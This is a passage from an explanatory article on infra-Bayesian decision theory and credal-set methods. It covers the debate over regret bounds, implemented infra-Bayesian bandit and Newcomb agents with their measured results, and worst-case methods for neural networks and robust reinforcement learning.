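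Byrnes also thought that Kosoy had a particular class of algorithms in mind, roughly those that update probabilities over a list of hypotheses. Kosoy disagreed, replying, "I'm thinking about a particular class of desiderata." A regret bound is a standard that an algorithm of any kind may meet. Kosoy compared it to a proof in cryptography, which covers every possible attack as long as its assumptions hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a theory of agents can improve people's reasoning even if nobody does calculations with it, just as the concepts of heat and work help engineers think about engines.

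Byrnes still doubted that such proofs were possible for very capable systems. In Byrnes's view, a system that invents new concepts has to choose what to think about and learn from the results, so the learning process itself pursues goals. A regret bound would then have to deal directly with the danger that these goals are wrong. Kosoy agreed that such systems choose their thoughts, and said that metacognitive agents were an attempt to formalise this.

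The theory needs tractable hypothesis classes even if it is used only as an ideal. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior, though nobody yet knows how to describe the right one. If that is true, the prior's hypothesis class must be efficiently learnable, because the existing algorithms already run on real computers. The hardness theorems then help to narrow the search by ruling out classes. A theory built on an intractable class would describe agents that no real system resembles, at least in the worst cases.

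Matolcsi was sceptical of both uses. Matolcsi didn't expect infra-Bayesianism to be very tractable and suspected that its laws would also need more detail than is feasible to work well. As with Napoleon, Matolcsi doubted that viewing real agents as approximations of the ideal would teach us much beyond the basic insight that agents update on evidence.

A third possible use is to check other systems. LessWrong lists an explanation of David Dalrymple's (davidad's) alignment plan under infra-Bayesianism. Before anyone relies on an AI system, the plan requires an explicit mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a proof that the system's behaviour is safe in that model. Davidad published a short introduction to imprecise beliefs in July 2026, which Kosoy and Pathak cite for cases where ordinary probabilities are not enough. With this approach the AI system needn't be infra-Bayesian,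 but someone still has to compute what its policy guarantees under a partial model.

That is the problem of evaluating a fixed policy in a robust MDP. It is tractable for rectangular polytopes and NP-hard in general, and a short proof of safety may not always exist. In the walker example, a tour of the graph is a short proof that the guarantee is low, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every graph without a tour. A verifier could drop the condition linking the states and use the larger, rectangular set. Any guarantee for the larger set also holds for the original one, though it may be much weaker. If the five-point graph contains a loop that the walker can reach and that avoids the start, the larger set would let Murphy keep the walker away from the start forever, and the guaranteed total would fall from at least 2.44 to 1.

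## Implemented agents and their measured results

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent, which they present as a proof of concept, handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, such as small bandits and Newcomb's problem. Other researchers have added credal sets to much larger neural networks, but without the rest of infra-Bayesian theory.

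### How the agent stores and updates beliefs

An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program keeps only the extreme minimal points, which are the minimal points that no mixture of other members can produce. These are enough to compute any lower expectation, because a mixture's value is never below the lowest value among the a-measures it combines.

Before renormalisation, the infra-Bayesian update is linear, so updating a mixture of points gives the same mixture of the updated points. The new set is therefore generated by the updated versions of the old set's extreme points. Some of these may no longer be extreme, but no other extreme points can appear, so the program only has to update its existing list and then renormalise.

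In a bandit, the order of the rounds doesn't matter, so the history of an arm is just two integers, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. A measure is a list of possible success probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and the history has probability

Σ cᵢ pᵢ^R (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R).

For example, suppose a measure gives equal weight to success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. After three pulls and two rewards, their weights are in the ratio 0.063 to 0.147, so the weight on 0.7 has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The predicted chance of success on the next pull is 0.58.

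At every step, the agent computes the lower expectation of each policy in a grid, where each policy assigns a probability to every available action. It then draws an action from the policy with the best lower expectation.

### How the cost grows

Storage barely grows with the number of steps, because the counts only gain digits. With E extreme points, k arms and n candidate probabilities per arm, the program stores about E × k × n weights. Computing each arm's expected reward under each measure takes about the same number of operations, and comparing G policies then takes G × E × k more.

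The grid is the first bottleneck. If probabilities vary in steps of 1%, the grid has 101 policies for two arms, about 4.6 million for five and about 4.3 trillion for ten. In an ordinary bandit, a designer could avoid the grid, because finding the policy with the best worst case over a finite list of measures is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. This shortcut may fail in Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on the policy itself.

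The number of extreme points can also grow exponentially with the number of laws. A prior over laws is a mixture, and each extreme point of the mixture combines one extreme point from every law. Ten laws with two extreme points each can produce 1,024 combinations, and thirty such laws can produce more than a billion. A program could instead store the laws separately and adjust their weights with the infra-Bayesian analogue of Bayes' theorem. Storage would then grow only in proportion to the number of laws. Laws that link the arms are harder to compress. Storing ten possible probabilities for each of ten arms takes a hundred entries if the arms are independent, but ten billion if every combination needs its own weight.

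The agent also looks only one step ahead. If its actions affected later states, it would have to compare plans for whole sequences of decisions, and there would quickly be too many plans to list, as with Gelb's encoding.

### Two bandits without traps

To check the code, Aryal and colleagues first gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same grid of hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, with a uniform prior. They ran both agents on four two-armed bandits in which the second arm was better by different margins. With the same random seeds, the two agents' curves coincided exactly, as expected, because infra-Bayesianism reduces to Bayesianism when there is only one measure.

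The second experiment uses the bandit with reward probabilities in [0.3, 0.7] for arm A and [0.4, 0.8] for arm B, and the probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls B, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that the probabilities are at one corner of the allowed region, and one of these corners, 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, favours A.

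The infra-Bayesian agent has lower worst-case regret, the reward lost per round compared with pulling the better arm. Its regret is highest, at 0.3, when A yields 0.7 and B yields 0.4. A Bayesian who always pulls A has a worst-case regret of 0.5, when A yields 0.3 and B yields 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also pull B, so the difference comes from the priors they chose for the comparison.

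They also defend the agent's refusal to switch when A keeps giving higher rewards, arguing that an adversary might be luring it. In repeated play, though, an agent can take advantage of A's higher rewards without giving up the long-run guarantee. Exp3 does nearly as well as the better arm in hindsight, so it keeps B's guarantee of 0.4 apart from a shortfall of at most a few thousandths per round for two arms and a million rounds. If A keeps giving 0.7, Exp3 averages almost 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian agent stays with B.

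### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

In this version the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The payoffs are therefore 10 or 0 for one-boxing and 11 or 1 for two-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), since the agent gets the extra dollar whenever it two-boxes. This reward changes with p at a rate of 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

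The agent has nothing to learn here, because the program gives it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Murphy has no choices to make either. The program calculates the prediction from the policy, as in Appel's acausal hypotheses, so it doesn't need the Nirvana trick and can allow randomised policies. Aryal and colleagues report that the method also works in other puzzles with predictors, including some whose best policies are randomised.

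They argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, while an evidential agent would do so for the wrong reason. The experiment can't show this, because an agent that reasons evidentially about whole policies would make the same choice at every level of predictor accuracy.

### A bandit with a trap

In the last experiment the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000.

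The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward more often, and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents use the same probabilities for the arms, but also have a prior for whether the world is risky. The table shows the results for agents that always take the action that currently looks best.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
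|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This helped very little when the prior was wrong, and the catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

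The numbers fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. That arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. So in a risky world, the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once, while the median Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than sixty times. In a safe world, each pull of the less rewarding arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100, having learned which arm gave rewards more often and avoided it.

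A Bayesian doesn't need a very accurate prior to be equally careful. If r is the probability of a risky world, the higher-paying arm gains 0.4 with probability 1 − r and loses 9.6 with probability r. The expected gain and loss are equal at r = 0.04, so a Bayesian who started at 50%, or even 10%, would also avoid the trap. The prior of 1% fails because it is below this threshold. In the mostly safe worlds, that prior is correct, and a Bayesian using it does far better than maximin.

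The infra-Bayesian agent never learns that a world is safe, because the arm it prefers behaves the same way in both kinds of world. In a safe world, its regret against the better arm therefore grows by 0.4 per pull. The regret theorems still count this as no regret, because a reward of 0.3 per pull is the most any agent can guarantee when both kinds of world are allowed.

Whether the world is risky stays fixed during a run, so a designer could represent the two possibilities as separate laws and require the agent to learn which is true. About 300 pulls of the suspicious arm without an accident would make a 1% risk per pull implausible. In a risky world, an agent that stopped at the first accident would make about 100 such pulls on average and lose about 960 in reward, as much as the better arm gains over 2,400 rounds in a safe world. Such a test makes little sense in a run of 100 pulls, but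 the loss would be negligible over a million.

### How far the results support the title

The title's claim holds in a narrow sense. Maximin gives the best worst case over the set by definition, and the experiments show a program computing it correctly. Aryal and colleagues also include the safe worlds in which their agent does badly, which usefully shows the downside of maximin.

The experiments give much weaker evidence of an advantage over reinforcement learning in general. The bandit experiments compare the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents whose priors are certain of one corner, badly wrong, or exactly right. None of the experiments includes Exp3 or existing methods for robust reinforcement learning. The true world also always lies within the infra-Bayesian agent's set. If arm B in the interval bandit succeeded only 10% of the time, an agent that took its ranges for granted would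 keep pulling it. The experiments therefore test agents that assign the wrong probabilities to their hypotheses, but not the harder case in which the hypotheses themselves are wrong.

Aryal and colleagues list large hypothesis classes, continuous states and function approximation (for example, using a neural network in place of a table) as open problems. They are working on decisions with several steps. They note that their regret bounds remain linear. None of the experiments tests the algorithms behind the sublinear regret theorems, such as Kosoy's learner for linear bandits.

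### Attaching credal sets to neural networks

A neural network that classifies images outputs one probability for each class. Credal methods replace this with a range for each class, and the ranges together define a credal set. A simple way to get the ranges is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and take the lowest and highest probability they give for each class.

Networks trained in the same way may all make the same mistake. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) therefore train each network for a different degree of change between the training data and the real world. One network learns from all the examples in each batch, another from only the half on which it currently does worst, and the others from fractions between half and all. The hard examples stand in for groups that may be more common after deployment.

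One experiment tested whether the sets widen on unfamiliar images. The networks were trained to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object, then given pictures from other collections. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. With twenty networks, and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, the method scored 97.4%, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Training five networks took about 6,570 seconds on one graphics processor, 5% more than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Running the networks on the test images took less than two seconds, but measuring the uncertainty took another 116.

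The improvement may depend on the details of training. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method with ten networks. On six collections of unfamiliar images, its scores were within half a percentage point of those for the ranges from an ordinary ensemble.

Large models are usually too expensive to train several times. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) gets probability ranges from a single trained network. The method adds a constant to the network's raw score for one class, and increases it until the probability the network assigns to the training labels falls to a chosen fraction of its maximum. It then lowers the score until the same limit is reached. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.6 and the allowed shifts are ±0.5, the range runs from about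 0.48 to 0.71.

Moving all the class scores together would give wider ranges. The upper ends would still be easy to compute, but finding the lower ends generally requires solving a non-convex problem, so the method moves one score at a time. It needs no further training and works on models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. However, it is less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. When the unfamiliar images showed a hundred other kinds of object, Löhr and colleagues measured a score of 85.9% for this method and about 92% for most of the ensembles.

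Methods that don't use credal sets can also get such results. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. When the task was to abstain on images the model would probably get wrong, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and ordinary probability distributions over predictions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes, measures uncertainty by the width of the resulting credal set, and adapts the method to large language models.

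### Choosing by the worst case

Most of these methods use the credal set only to measure uncertainty, but Löhr and colleagues also use it to make decisions. For each new input, their method looks for training examples that are similar in the network's internal representation. The more it finds, the smaller the credal set. Training takes about a tenth as much computation as training an ensemble of ten, because it requires only one network and one more pass through the data.

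One test of the decision rule used a simulated hospital where patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis. The penalty is 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy one to intensive care. Some septic patients look healthy, and the training data contain very few examples of one kind of sepsis. Compared with an ordinary network, the method reduced the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. When the same rule was applied to the credal sets of an ensemble, it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care, and the average penalty was about three times the ordinary network's.

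A driving task tests the rule on a sequence of decisions, without a neural network. A car can take a short road through three dangerous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long safe detour. About 27% of drives on the short road end in a crash, but its expected reward is still higher, at 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The agent plans its route from a fixed dataset with between 1 and 50 observations of each dangerous square.

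If the agent has seen no crash on a square in k observations, its credal set allows a crash probability of up to 1 − 0.15^(1/k). This bound is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The credal agent took the detour throughout and never crashed. An agent with the same aversion to bad outcomes but a single estimate of each probability drove into danger while it had little data, because it treated the risk as zero when no crashes had been recorded.

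The credal set explains only part of this success. Löhr and colleagues minimise the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes, whereas infra-Bayesianism maximises the worst-case *expected* reward. Once it knew that each square had a 10% chance of a crash, an infra-Bayesian agent with the same rewards would take the short road, because its expected reward is 20.4, compared with 14 for the alternative. To prevent this, the designer would have to increase the penalty for crashes.

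### Robust reinforcement learning with learned models

Many problems are too large for anyone to write down a credal set for every state and action. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains several neural networks on a fixed dataset to predict what happens after each action. The agent can't try out actions during training. It estimates each action's value using whichever network predicts the worst result.

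Suppose three networks value a rarely tried action at 10, 9 and 2, and a familiar one at 7, 7 and 6. The rare action has the higher average, but its worst value is 2 and the familiar action's is 6, so the agent chooses the familiar one. The networks' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, which makes the agent cautious about actions it knows little about. The extra computation is modest, because an ensemble of three networks makes three predictions where an ordinary method makes one. The lowest of the three values is also the minimum over the whole credal set that the ensemble generates, because no mixture can have a lower expected value than its lowest component.

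The method lets Murphy pick a different network for every state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, keeps planning tractable, and *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it too. Rectangularity can make the agent too cautious, because Murphy may combine the worst predictions of several networks into a world that is impossible under every one of them.

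*Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that worst-case analysis is generally too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. The paper favours doing well on average over the set of possible environments. Averaging requires a probability distribution over that set, so this approach gives up the Knightian uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism was meant to preserve.

### The parts of the theory that are missing

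All these larger systems use sets of probability distributions, and the driving agent and the method with learned models also choose by the worst case. None of them uses the infra-Bayesian update rule. Leaving it out does no harm in the driving task, where the agent makes its whole plan in advance. It also does no harm when Murphy chooses separately at every state, because the agent can then work backwards to a plan that it will have no reason to change later. The rule would matter if one unknown fact affected several branches, as the share of black balls did in the urn.

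The larger gap is that the methods for neural networks build one credal set from the training data instead of learning from a class of laws, and no theorem shows that the agent's later rewards will approach a guaranteed value. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers regret bounds for worlds with states, but these experiments have not tested learners with such bounds.

The worst case over a set is also informative only if the set contains the truth, and sets built from neural networks can badly fail this condition. Löhr and colleagues trained networks to recognise blood cells and then tested them on photographs of the retina. An ordinary ensemble's credal sets indicated more uncertainty about the retina than about blood cells in only about 7% of comparisons, so an agent that relied on those sets would usually have been more confident about the images it had never learned to classify.
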